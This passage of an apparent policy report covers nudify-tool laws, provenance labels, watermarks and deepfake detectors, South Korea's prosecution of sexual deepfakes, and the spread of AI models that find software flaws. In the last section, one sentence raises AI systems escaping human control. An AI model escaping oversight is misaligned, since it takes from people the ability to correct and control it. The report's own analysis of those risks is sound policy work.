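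Minnesota replies that it has a strong interest in stopping these images and that legislatures can act against the tools that produce them. A law against sharing an image applies only after someone has shared it, and Chiu says victims can rarely find out which site made it.

The objection to the wording is still persuasive, because a ban limited to sexual images made without consent would cover nearly all of the abuse and restrict much less legitimate speech. But it would be difficult to prove what the operator knew. Some nudify bots on the messaging app Telegram already tell users to get the person's consent, but none that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined had a way to check whether they had it. A narrower law would therefore need to make operators verify consent, because otherwise they could blame their customers.

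Even a disputed ban can influence a company with a public business to protect. xAI had already changed Grok in Minnesota before the September ruling (Ticong, 2026, *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*). An anonymous operator who can switch to another web address has much less reason to comply.

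## Synthetic media: provenance labels, watermarks and detectors

The technology behind fake nudes can also clone a relative's voice for a scam or fabricate a politician's speech. Provenance labels, watermarks and detectors can help people work out where a picture, recording or video came from.

| Tool | How it works | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
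| Provenance data | A camera, editing program or AI tool attaches a signed record to the file | A recognised product signed the record, and the file hasn't changed since | Very little, because most files never had a record and many lose it |
| Watermark | An AI company hides a signal in the picture or sound itself | That company's tool very probably made or edited the file | The checker can't find that company's mark, but another tool could have made the file |
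| Detector | Software looks for traces of AI in a file that carries no mark | The file resembles known AI output | The file doesn't resemble the AI output that the detector can recognise |

Bengio and colleagues find that the use of AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on its prevalence and severity are limited. This makes it hard to say how much harm provenance labels, watermarks or detectors prevent. Most of the evidence is about whether these tools work technically and whether companies use them.

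### How a file carries a signed record

The main standard for provenance data comes from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Meta. Suppose a news photographer takes a picture at a protest with a camera that supports the standard:

1. The camera writes a record of when and where it took the picture. An AI image generator would instead record that AI created the file.
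2. The camera computes a cryptographic hash of the picture, which will reveal any later change, and adds it to the record.
3. The camera signs the record with a private key. The signer is the device, not the photographer, whose identity the core standard doesn't cover.
4. The photographer crops the picture in an editing program that supports the standard. The program adds a new signed record of the crop and keeps the earlier one.
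5. A reader's browser or a social network recomputes the hash and checks the signature. It also checks that the signer's certificate came from an authority on a list that C2PA maintains, as the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains.

According to C2PA, a product must pass a review of its security and its compliance with the standard before it can receive a certificate, so manufacturers can't simply issue their own.

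If every check succeeds, the reader knows that a recognised product signed the record and that nobody has changed the picture since. As with signed email, this shows where the picture came from but not whether it is misleading, since the camera would also sign a photograph of a staged protest.

A missing record shows much less, because using the standard is optional and the record can disappear when someone takes a screenshot or uses software that doesn't support it. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust files without a record. Its partial remedy for lost records is to keep a copy online and find it through a watermark or a fingerprint of the picture.

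### Watermarks in the picture itself

A watermark is part of the image, so it can survive when the attached record is lost. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system Google uses for its AI images. After a model generates an image, a neural network called an encoder slightly changes the pixels in a pattern people aren't meant to notice. A second network, the decoder, later scores any image for how strongly it shows the pattern.

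Google still has to decide how high a score counts as a watermark. One method that Gowal and colleagues recommend compares the score with those of images known to have no watermark:

p = (1 + number of unmarked images that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + total number of unmarked images)

Suppose the comparison set contains 9,999 unmarked images and four of them score at least as high as the image being tested. Then p is 5 in 10,000, or 0.05%. If the comparison set is representative and Google reports a watermark only when p is 0.1% or lower, it will wrongly flag at most about one unmarked image in 1,000.

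A version of the watermarking system for outside partners was tested on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of everyday edit, including compression and colour changes. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the decoder found 99.98% of the watermarks, compared with 90.62% for the best rival system. When every edit was at its most severe setting, the decoder still found 99.72%.

These results are excellent for ordinary handling, but they come from the system's developer and don't show how well the watermark survives deliberate attempts to remove it. Gowal and colleagues say that perfect security is impossible and that they tried to make attacks difficult and expensive. Someone might also forge the watermark on a real photograph. One safeguard is to keep fingerprints of the images the AI generates and accept a watermark only if the image also matches a fingerprint.

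The larger limitation is that only some AI output carries these marks. Google had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026 (Tarre, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*, 2026). That month OpenAI added Google's watermark to its images alongside C2PA data, and it later extended the watermark to audio and, in the EU, text (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). But the makers of many other AI tools have little incentive to mark their output (The Next Web, *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID*), and someone who runs an open-weight model at home can leave the marks out.

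A check that finds no label or watermark is only weak evidence that a file is real. OpenAI's *Content provenance* tells developers not to treat such a result as proof that a person made the file, or even that OpenAI's tools didn't make it.

### What platforms do with the marks

Most people will never run a checking tool, so they depend on social networks to read the marks and display a label. Indicator tested this in October 2025 by publishing 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label them. The platforms labelled 169 posts, or 33%, and Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label files from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool.

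Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second audit in March 2026, which used more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), by the news industry standards body IPTC, explains where many of the labels were lost.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Known gaps |
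|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Doesn't read the older metadata format that Meta uses |
| Pinterest | 67% | Couldn't read Google's version of C2PA data, though it read OpenAI's |
| YouTube | About 50% | Missed images from Meta |
| TikTok | About a third | Missed images from Meta |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | Apparently doesn't read C2PA data |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised files from two of the three AI companies, which would explain why both scored 67%. These are ordinary compatibility problems. IPTC suggests that AI companies write the label in both formats, which would help even before the platforms fix their software. A C2PA leader at Adobe also told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally, without showing it to users.

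In these audits, nobody tried to hide that the files were synthetic. Deceptive files matter most, and they are more likely to come from a tool that adds no marks or to have lost their marks before reaching a platform, so platforms would presumably label fewer of them.

Tools for checking a file directly were also often missing or unreliable. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked at 13 companies whose AI products make images, video or audio. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven had no dedicated public tool, and that only one of the others had a tool that recognised all the test images from its own generator.

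### The new duties in Europe and California

Companies made their early promises voluntarily, but marking is now a legal duty in the EU and California.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 of the EU's AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act took effect |
| 30 September 2026 | California extended its law to smaller AI companies |
| 2 December 2026 | The EU's marking duty reached AI systems that were already on the market before August |
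| 2027 and 2028 | California adds duties for large platforms, sites that host AI systems and makers of cameras and other recording devices |

Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, companies that provide AI systems must put machine-readable marks on AI-generated images, audio, video and text (European Commission, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*). Organisations that use these systems to publish deepfakes must also add a label that people can see or hear without a special tool. Obvious satire and art still need a label, but it must not spoil the work. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

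A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply with the AI Act's transparency requirements, and more than 180 organisations had signed it by August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The code states that no single marking technique is reliable enough. In most cases it asks for at least two, such as signed metadata and a hidden watermark, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). Text of under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, doesn't need a watermark.

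California's AI transparency law originally covered only AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the September amendment removed this threshold. The amendment also dropped a requirement to offer users a visible label. Companies must still embed a hidden mark in images, video and audio where technically feasible, and provide a free tool that checks for it. The mark must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult" to remove. Violations can cost up to $5,000 each, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026). Only public authorities can enforce the law, and Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes that victims can't sue under it.

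The platform duties may matter most, because the audits found platforms ignoring marks that were already in the files. Other states are following California. Washington's law has the same provenance requirements and takes effect in February 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag*.

Both laws have gaps where abuse is likely. The European labelling duty doesn't apply to a private individual who makes a deepfake and posts it on social media. In California, if a company learns that an identifiable licensee has modified its system so that it no longer complies, the company has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. A notified licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. But the company doesn't have to look for such changes, and it can't notify someone who downloaded a model anonymously.

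### Detectors and people outside the laboratory

Only detectors, of the three tools, could catch fakes from people who avoid marking them. A detector learns from examples, like the classifiers that look for new abuse images. It may do badly on files from a generator that wasn't in its training examples, or on files that a platform has compressed. Gowal and colleagues consider detectors generally less reliable than watermarks, and expect detection to get harder as generators improve.

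In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues tested open-source detectors on real and fake files that had circulated online in 2024. The detectors had done well on earlier academic test sets. From their results on those sets, performance on a standard measure of how well a detector separates real files from fakes fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Commercial detectors did better but still fell short of human forensic analysts. Generators and detectors have changed since then, so the exact figures may no longer hold, but a score from a developer's own test set is a poor guide to performance elsewhere.

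Ordinary people do little better than guessing at telling synthetic media from real media. Diel and colleagues combined 56 studies with 86,155 participants and found that people classified about 56% of files correctly, with a margin of error that included the 50% expected from guessing. In a later Microsoft quiz, about 12,500 people judged whether images were real or AI-generated and were right 62% of the time. Advice to look for strange hands or odd lighting also goes out of date as generators improve.

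### When a detector's warning is worth something

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if fakes are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real files, and a platform runs it on a million files of which 1,000 are fake:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake files | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Real files | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| Total | 50,900 | 949,100 | 1,000,000 |

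Fewer than 2% of the flagged files are fake. If the platform labelled every flagged file as AI-generated, it would mislabel about 53 real files for every fake it caught.

Watermark detectors need a low false-alarm rate for the same reason. At the 0.1% false-alarm rate used in the SynthID test, a search of a million images, 1,000 of them watermarked, would find nearly all 1,000 but also wrongly flag about 999 others. A company that scans everything on a platform would need a much stricter threshold than one that checks a few suspicious files.

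The detector is still useful for triage, or choosing which files to examine first. It has narrowed a million files to 50,900 that contain 95% of the fakes. Reviewing these at two minutes each would take staff about 1,700 hours, so most platforms would want to narrow the list further. If a second detector had the same accuracy and its mistakes were independent of the first's, running it on the flagged files would leave about 3,400, of which 27% would be fake. In practice, the two may well fail on the same files, so the gain would be smaller.

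A newsroom can usually draw a firmer conclusion from a flag than a platform can, because the files it checks are more likely to be fake to begin with. The detector flags 95% of fakes and 5% of real files, so a flag multiplies the odds that a file is fake by 19. For a random file on the platform, the odds rise from 1:999 to 19:999, a probability of about 2%. Suppose instead that an anonymous account sends a journalist a video of a minister taking a bribe, and the journalist thinks it as likely to be fake as real. A flag then raises the odds from 1:1 to 19:1, a probability of 95%.

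The journalist can also ask for the original file, look for other recordings and compare the room with known photographs. Provenance data helps with this work, because a signed record can confirm that a video came from a particular news organisation or camera model.

Courts can also check a recording by hearing from the person who made it and having an expert examine the device. C2PA gives the example of a human rights worker who films police violence with a camera that signs its footage, which could help get the footage admitted as evidence. A detector's score alone would be a weak basis for a verdict, because an error rate measured in a laboratory may not apply to a grainy phone video, and the software may not show how it reached its result.

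### Deception and humiliation

Labels can reduce harm that depends on a false belief. If a fabricated video shows a bank failing, a visible label could stop some viewers from rushing to withdraw their money. But the label has to reach them before they act. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. A mark that might be found in a file later doesn't protect someone on a live call, who would do better to hang up and call the colleague on a known number.

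People can also be influenced by videos they know are fake. Clark and Lewandowsky showed participants a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many participants who were warned that the video was fake, and believed the warning, still let it influence their judgement of the person's guilt. A label therefore removes only part of a deepfake's influence.

Sexual deepfakes cause much of their harm without deceiving anyone. People who asked forums for fake nudes of their classmates knew the images would be fake, as did visitors to a site called MrDeepfakes. A woman whose colleagues pass around a fake nude of her is humiliated even if every copy is labelled as fake.

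A label may still help in some of these cases. It could reassure an employer who would otherwise believe the picture, or weaken a blackmailer's threat to pass it off as real. Marks that identify the AI tool could also help victims and police find out which service made an image, which they usually can't do now. But none of this undoes the humiliation, so victims still need the images taken down, and lawmakers need a way to reduce how many people make.

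The EU's ban on AI nudify tools, which took effect on 2 December, applies whether or not the images carry a label. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than double the maximum for failing to mark AI output.

### When someone calls a real recording fake

Realistic fakes also make it easier to deny real events, which researchers call the "liar's dividend". In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally in Detroit was AI-generated. In 2023, Tesla's lawyers, defending a lawsuit over a fatal crash, argued that recorded statements by Elon Musk might be deepfakes, and the judge called the argument "deeply troubling".

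*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno) reports survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults on whether politicians gain support by falsely calling a real scandal misinformation. The false claim raised support when participants read about the scandal, but had little or no effect when they saw it on video. The video result is reassuring, but the experiments took place before realistic AI video became widely available, and people may find the excuse more believable now.

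Provenance data can help an honest witness. If a phone signs a video when it records it, someone who calls the video fake has to explain how the signature got there. But most real recordings have no such signature, and some people have good reasons to avoid one, such as a whistleblower who worries that the provenance data will reveal when and where they were filming. The World Privacy Forum warns that the absence of C2PA data can count against a file. If people came to expect signatures, a politician could dismiss a genuine recording from an older phone because it didn't have one.

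While platforms miss so many fakes, the absence of an AI label can't prove that a recording is real. Viewers who often see AI labels may even assume that everything unlabelled is authentic. In an experiment with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi also found that labelling a headline as AI-generated made people less likely to believe it, whether or not it was true. A real recording wrongly labelled as AI-generated would therefore be easier to discredit.

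Detectors can also help a liar dismiss a genuine recording as fake. If each detector wrongly flags 5% of real files, and their errors are independent, a politician who runs a genuine video through five detectors has a 23% chance that at least one will flag it as fake, and can publicise only that result. An investigator should therefore choose the detectors before seeing any results and report all of the results.

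In the Detroit case, other photographs, video and thousands of people who had been there contradicted the claim. A secret recording of a private conversation does not have thousands of witnesses, so a signature from the recording device is much more valuable.

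## Sexual deepfakes: prosecuting the makers

Anyone with a phone can make a fake nude of a classmate in a few minutes, and police can't stop someone who does it alone at home. Prosecution reduces the number of fakes only if it deters people from making or sharing them. South Korea has probably pursued prosecution harder than any other country, and its police publish enough figures to roughly check the results.

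### South Korea's crackdown

In August 2024, South Korean media exposed Telegram chat rooms where users shared fake sexual images of women and girls they knew, often sorted by school or university. One channel that offered to generate such images had about 220,000 members. OPB's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (2024) reports that police booked 178 suspects in the first seven months of that year, 74% of them aged 10 to 19.

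Police launched a crackdown on 28 August, and parliament changed the law a month later. Until then, making a sexual deepfake was a crime only if the maker intended to distribute it. The new law dropped that condition and raised the maximum prison sentence for making or distributing one from five years to seven. It also made it a crime to possess, buy, save or watch one, punishable by up to three years in prison. In June 2025, police gained the power to go undercover when the victims are adults (장, 2026, *사이버성폭력 사범 1506명 검거…절반이 10대*). Before that, they could do so only for crimes against minors.

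Recorded cases rose steeply and then fell. In the table below, the figures for 2023 and early 2024 come from OPB, the figures for the first full year of the crackdown come from The Korea Herald, and the latest figures come from 김 (2026), *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거*.

| Period | Deepfake cases | Average per month | Teenage share of suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 180 | 15 | – |
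| January–July 2024 | 297 | 42 | 74% |
| November 2024–October 2025 | 1,553 | 129 | 62% |
| 17 November 2025–31 October 2026 | 1,168 | 102 | 59% |

### More crime, more reporting or more policing

The number of recorded cases depends on how many people make fakes, how many victims find out and go to the police, and how many cases police find on their own. It also depends on the law, since until it changed in 2024, someone who only watched a deepfake couldn't become a suspect.

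Police received 921 reports between January and 14 October 2024, 476 of them after the crackdown began, according to The Phnom Penh Post. Reports rose from about two a day before the crackdown to ten a day during it. Offending is unlikely to have risen fivefold just as police started making arrests. Many victims had probably kept quiet, or didn't know the images existed until they read about the chat rooms. Reports peaked at an average of 17.57 a day and had slowed by the end of October, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Arrest 506 Deepfake Sexual Crime Suspects and Detain 23 This Year*. Police credited the arrests for the slowdown, but news coverage was also fading.

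But offending had probably risen as well, because the numbers were growing before the scandal broke. Police were already recording nearly three times as many cases a month as in 2023. The government's media regulator received almost 6,500 requests to act on sexual deepfakes between January and July, four times as many as a year earlier.

After the scandal, the causes of the rising figures become very hard to separate. A support centre for victims received 1,384 reports of manipulated images in 2024, up from 423 in 2023, according to South China Morning Post's *In South Korea, digital sex crimes soar amid rise in AI*. The centre keeps its own count, but that count also depends on victims coming forward. Arrests for all online sex crimes rose by 47.8% in the first full year of the crackdown. Officials attributed the rise partly to easier AI tools and partly to the broader law.

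### The fall in 2026

Police recorded 1,176 deepfake offences between January and October 2026, 26% fewer than the 1,603 in the same months of 2025. They credit tougher punishment and the government's wider response. The totals are slightly inconsistent, because the 1,176 is higher than the 1,168 for a longer period that includes those ten months. But both sets of figures show a fall of about a quarter, so recorded offences probably did fall.

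Weaker policing probably doesn't explain the fall. Undercover operations against online sex crimes more than tripled, and recorded online sex crimes barely changed, from 4,413 one year to 4,411 the next. A drop in reporting is more plausible. If there were 20,000 victims each year, and police recorded 8% of cases in 2025 and 6% in 2026, the count would fall from 1,600 to 1,200 even though the number of victims stayed the same.

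The regulator's figures also point the other way. The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026) gives the number of sexual deepfakes that reached the regulator for review:

| Year | Videos for review | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7,187 | 599 |
| 2024 | 23,109 | 1,926 |
| 2025 | 15,808 | 1,317 |
| January–August 2026 | 17,378 | 2,172 |

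These are counts of videos, whereas the police count offences. One person can make hundreds of videos, and copies of old ones can keep appearing for years. Some of the rise may also come from police searching harder. In six months of the latest crackdown, they asked the regulator and other bodies to delete or block 37,687 videos of all kinds, according to NewsTomato's *경찰, 사이버성폭력 1506명 검거…피의자 70% 이상 10·20대* (2026). But the number of videos for review per recorded deepfake offence rose from about eight in 2025 to about 18 in 2026. Fewer people may be making fakes but each making many more, in which case victims as a group may be no better off.

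No published study appears to isolate the deterrent effect of prosecution on sexual deepfakes, in South Korea or anywhere else. South Korea's new law, arrests, publicity and school campaigns came at roughly the same time, and there is no comparison group. An anonymous yearly survey asking students whether they had made a sexual deepfake, or knew of one depicting them, would be better evidence than police counts. Some deterrence is plausible, mainly because recorded offences fell while police were looking harder for them.

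### How police find the person responsible

Victims often have a good idea of who the offender is. In 서울신문's *다시 만나자” 딥페이크 유포·협박… 가해자 43% ‘전 연인’* (2026), 42.5% of female victims named a former partner. Even when an anonymous account posts the fake, the original photograph may narrow the list of suspects if it came from a class chat or a private social media page that few people can see.

One arrest can also lead to many others. Police caught a man in his twenties who had advertised on social media that he would turn customers' photographs of people they knew into sexual videos. They then arrested 112 of his buyers, all of them men. A buyer has to send the seller a photograph and usually a payment, so he leaves more evidence than someone who uses a model on his own computer.

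Between November 2025 and October 2026, police carried out 879 undercover operations and made 877 arrests through them, about a quarter of all their arrests for online sex crimes. Since March 2026, tips from foreign organisations such as the American reporting centre NCMEC have led to 165 investigations and 70 arrests.

Police often find more on suspects' phones and computers than they were looking for. In September 2026, an investigation that began with Busan police going undercover in a Telegram room led to the arrest of a Seoul police officer. He had allegedly made more than 400 sexual deepfakes of people he knew, over more than two years. He had about 5,600 illegal images and videos, including child abuse material, according to Jung (2026), in *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes*.

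### Offenders with something to lose

Deterrence depends more on the certainty of punishment than on its severity, and the typical maker of a sexual deepfake is much easier to catch than a ransomware gang. He lives in the same country as his victim, often attends the same school, and may have no experience of hiding his identity. He could lose his friends, his place at school or his job after a police visit, so even a mild penalty can be a serious threat.

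People who make sexual deepfakes may not realise that they are committing a crime. Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in the Seoul police, told a forum in August that many young suspects treated deepfakes as entertainment to share with friends. *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (Jung, 2026) reports that more than 90% of suspects in deepfake cases were in their teens or twenties. Many young customers of DDoS-for-hire services were similarly unaware that they were breaking the law. A widely reported arrest can correct this misunderstanding even if the penalty stays the same.

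Someone who makes a sexual deepfake at home and shows nobody has almost no chance of getting caught, but if they share it, every person who receives it might tell the victim or a teacher. Prosecution therefore probably deters sharing more than making. That would still prevent a lot of harm, because much of the humiliation comes from knowing that other people have seen the image.

The threat of arrest is also greater for people who keep offending. If each shared fake carried an independent 1% chance of arrest, someone who shared 100 would face a 63% chance. A teenager who thinks only about the first picture may ignore a 1% risk.

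### Narrower laws in the United States, broader ones in Britain

In May 2025, the American *TAKE IT DOWN Act* made it a federal crime to publish a sexual deepfake of an identifiable person without consent. The maximum sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if they are a minor. Unlike the South Korean law, the Act doesn't cover someone who makes a fake of an adult and keeps it. The first person convicted under the Act was an Ohio man who pleaded guilty in April 2026. He also pleaded guilty to other offences, including cyberstalking, which has a longer maximum sentence, so prosecutors already had a way to punish some of the worst cases.

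The US Constitution also limits what lawmakers can criminalize. In one Wisconsin case, Instagram's report to NCMEC led police to a man who had allegedly used an image generator to make child abuse images. In 2025 a federal judge dismissed the possession charge, ruling that the First Amendment protects a person who privately keeps obscene images at home if they don't show a real child. The ruling wouldn't protect someone who sent the images to others. The judge let the other charges proceed, and prosecutors appealed the dismissal.

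England and Wales made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes of adults in January 2024, and to create one or ask someone else to create one in early 2026. The offence of asking is useful against people like the 112 South Korean buyers, who didn't make the videos. British law has treated realistic fake images of child abuse much like photographs since the 1990s. In October 2024, a judge in Bolton sentenced a man to 18 years in prison for offences that included using AI to turn ordinary photographs of children into abuse images, some for paying customers. He had also encouraged other people to rape children, so his sentence doesn't show the usual penalty for making images alone.

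### Prosecuting children

South Korea's crackdown has brought many children into contact with the police. Between November 2024 and October 2025, 895 of the suspects in deepfake cases were teenagers. Earlier, by mid-October 2024, police had caught 71 suspects under 14, the age of criminal responsibility. A criminal record can follow a boy for decades because of something he did in an afternoon, and critics reasonably ask whether education would be a better response than prosecution.

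South Korea's system does make some allowance for this. In July 2026, police referred eight boys who had made and shared fakes of ten girls at their middle school, according to 서울신문's *같은 학교 여학생 사진으로 음란물 제작…중학생 8명 송치* (2026). The four aged 14 or over went to prosecutors, and the four younger boys went to a juvenile court, which can order measures such as counselling instead of a criminal penalty. Police also detained only 148 (4%) of the 3,430 people they arrested for online sex crimes in the latest year.

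Diversion (dealing with an offender outside the ordinary criminal courts) has its own risks. According to 이데일리's *지인들 알몸 합성해 뿌린 '그놈'…잡고 보니 동대문서 경찰* (2026), prosecutors had let the Seoul officer off without a trial for a similar offence before he joined the police. His case is a reason to attach conditions, such as deleting every copy and attending counselling, and to check that the offender meets them. It doesn't show that diversion usually fails, because the news rarely covers people who stop after a warning.

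ReSET, a group that monitors online sex crimes, told the Associated Press that more boys were consuming deepfake pornography for fun because the authorities had ignored women's demands for stronger punishment (ABC News, *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict*).

Schools can act much faster than courts. They can separate the offender from the victim within a day, ask students to delete copies and help the victim report the images. Delay can do further harm. A private school in Pennsylvania received a tip about fake nudes in November 2023, but police didn't learn of it until the next year. Prosecutors charged two boys in December 2024, by which time investigators had identified about 60 victims.

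South Korean police officers also visit schools to explain the law and the harm that deepfakes do. Teenagers made up about 80% of deepfake suspects in autumn 2024 and 59% in the latest year. The school visits could explain the drop, but so could the new undercover powers, which let police pursue more crimes against adults.

### The offenders police don't reach

Police will never catch most people who make sexual deepfakes. They caught roughly 1,450 suspects in the first full year of the crackdown, less than 1% of the number of members in that one Telegram channel. Many members probably lived abroad or never made an image, so the chance of a maker being caught could be higher. But no police force could investigate every fake, and the threat of prosecution will deter teenagers less if they notice how many of their friends get away with it.

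Police also depend on foreign companies to identify anonymous users. South Korean police sent 26,697 requests for data to foreign messaging services and platforms and received responses to about 58%. Foreign sites rarely remove images at the regulator's request, so the regulator asks South Korean internet providers to block the pages, which people outside the country can still open.

Police can still reach some of the people behind these sites. In the latest year they arrested 38 people suspected of running illegal sites and shut down about 70 sites or destroyed their original videos. Cho wants South Korea to join the Budapest Convention, a treaty that helps police obtain evidence from other countries. The Council of Europe invited South Korea in 2023, but the country had not joined by August 2026.

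## AI that finds software flaws: preparing before it spreads

Defenders had some warning about AI that finds software flaws, whereas police and platforms in the earlier cases were mostly reacting to tools that had already spread. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find serious flaws in widely used programs and build working attacks on them without human help. Because Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread soon, it kept the model from the public and gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first.

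### Why a dangerous capability gets cheaper

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* why a head start like this is temporary. Building the world's best model gets more expensive each year, but matching an earlier model's abilities gets cheaper. A government can track the most advanced AI by watching the few companies with enormous computing clusters, but to stop novices from hacking a power grid, it has to restrict a fixed level of AI capability that more and more people can afford.

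Toner says a task that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later, and compares this to an imaginary world in which a small nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed AI capability would likewise become more invasive and less effective.

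In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) measured part of this trend using test results for more than 5,000 downloadable language models. The size a model needed to reach one fixed score fell about tenfold in a year. Puri cautions that developers may tune models to do well on such tests, so a small model may be less useful than its score suggests.

If the capability is going to spread anyway, defenders need to use the time before it does. Toner calls this time the adaptation buffer. It starts when people can clearly foresee what criminals will soon be able to do, and ends when the capability is widely available. In the meantime, governments could help power and water companies rework their security, encourage companies to build the newest AI into defensive software, and plan how to recover from a major attack.

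Toner proposes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep their most capable models private for a while, so that open equivalents arrive months or years later. Researchers can also forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, for example through trials of how much a model helps novices, so that the buffer starts sooner.

The strategy could still fail. Toner is pessimistic about a world where AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil. Even a single threat could do huge damage if the buffer is very short, if infrastructure operators can't change their practices in time, or if a new technique suddenly makes models that are already public much better at hacking. Toner limits the argument to misuse by people and is less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

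### Who got Mythos, and when open models caught up

Anthropic called its programme for defenders Project Glasswing and named 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

| 2026 | Access for defenders | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| April | Launch partners and over 40 other organisations get Mythos Preview | – |
| June | Anthropic admits about 150 more organisations | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performs like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier |
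| July | – | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is still well below the newest closed models |
| August | – | Z.ai releases GLM-5.3, which can build complete attacks by itself |
| October | Anthropic reorganises access into three tiers | – |
| November | – | Moonshot AI publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matches a closed model from June |

The June expansion covered more than 15 countries and brought in industries such as power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic estimated that a major attack on a typical partner could affect more than 100 million people. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* describes the three tiers introduced in October, which merged Glasswing with a separate programme for security professionals.

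The length of the buffer depends on the open-weight lag, which is how many months the best downloadable models are behind the best closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. By May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the lag in general ability had averaged four months since January.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the lag for hacking. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests on 70 short tasks and on simulated computer networks. One of the simulated attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and on the longer attacks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag was 6 to 10 months.

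It's less clear when open models reached the level of Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic in September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) said that open models at that level "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and an independent measure is less alarming. According to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so those models date from January or February, before Mythos Preview came out.

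The buffer after Mythos Preview had probably ended by the time Kimi K3.1 Pro was released. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that it performs about as well as a later Mythos model, from June, on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. The buffer therefore lasted about four months if GLM-5.3 ended it, and about seven if Kimi K3.1 Pro did.

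The length of the buffer was fairly predictable. Adding AISI's estimated lag of 4 to 7 months to April gives an end date between August and November. AISI had warned that it couldn't tell from this estimate whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump that closed models made that spring, but open models did repeat it. Anthropic forecast in June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and it later reported that the first had arrived in less than three.

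These comparisons don't show that an open model can break into a well-defended company. In AISI's earlier tests, the simulated networks had no staff fighting back and no penalty for setting off alarms. The three new networks had stronger security measures, but they were still simulations. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort in the earlier tests to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. GLM-5.2 was also cheaper to use, at about $46 for a long simulated attack, compared with $85 for the closed models it matched.

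For most organisations, the useful part of the buffer was shorter than four to seven months. A small hospital outside the programme couldn't use Mythos Preview in April and benefited only after a supplier had found a flaw, written a fix and sent it out.

### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

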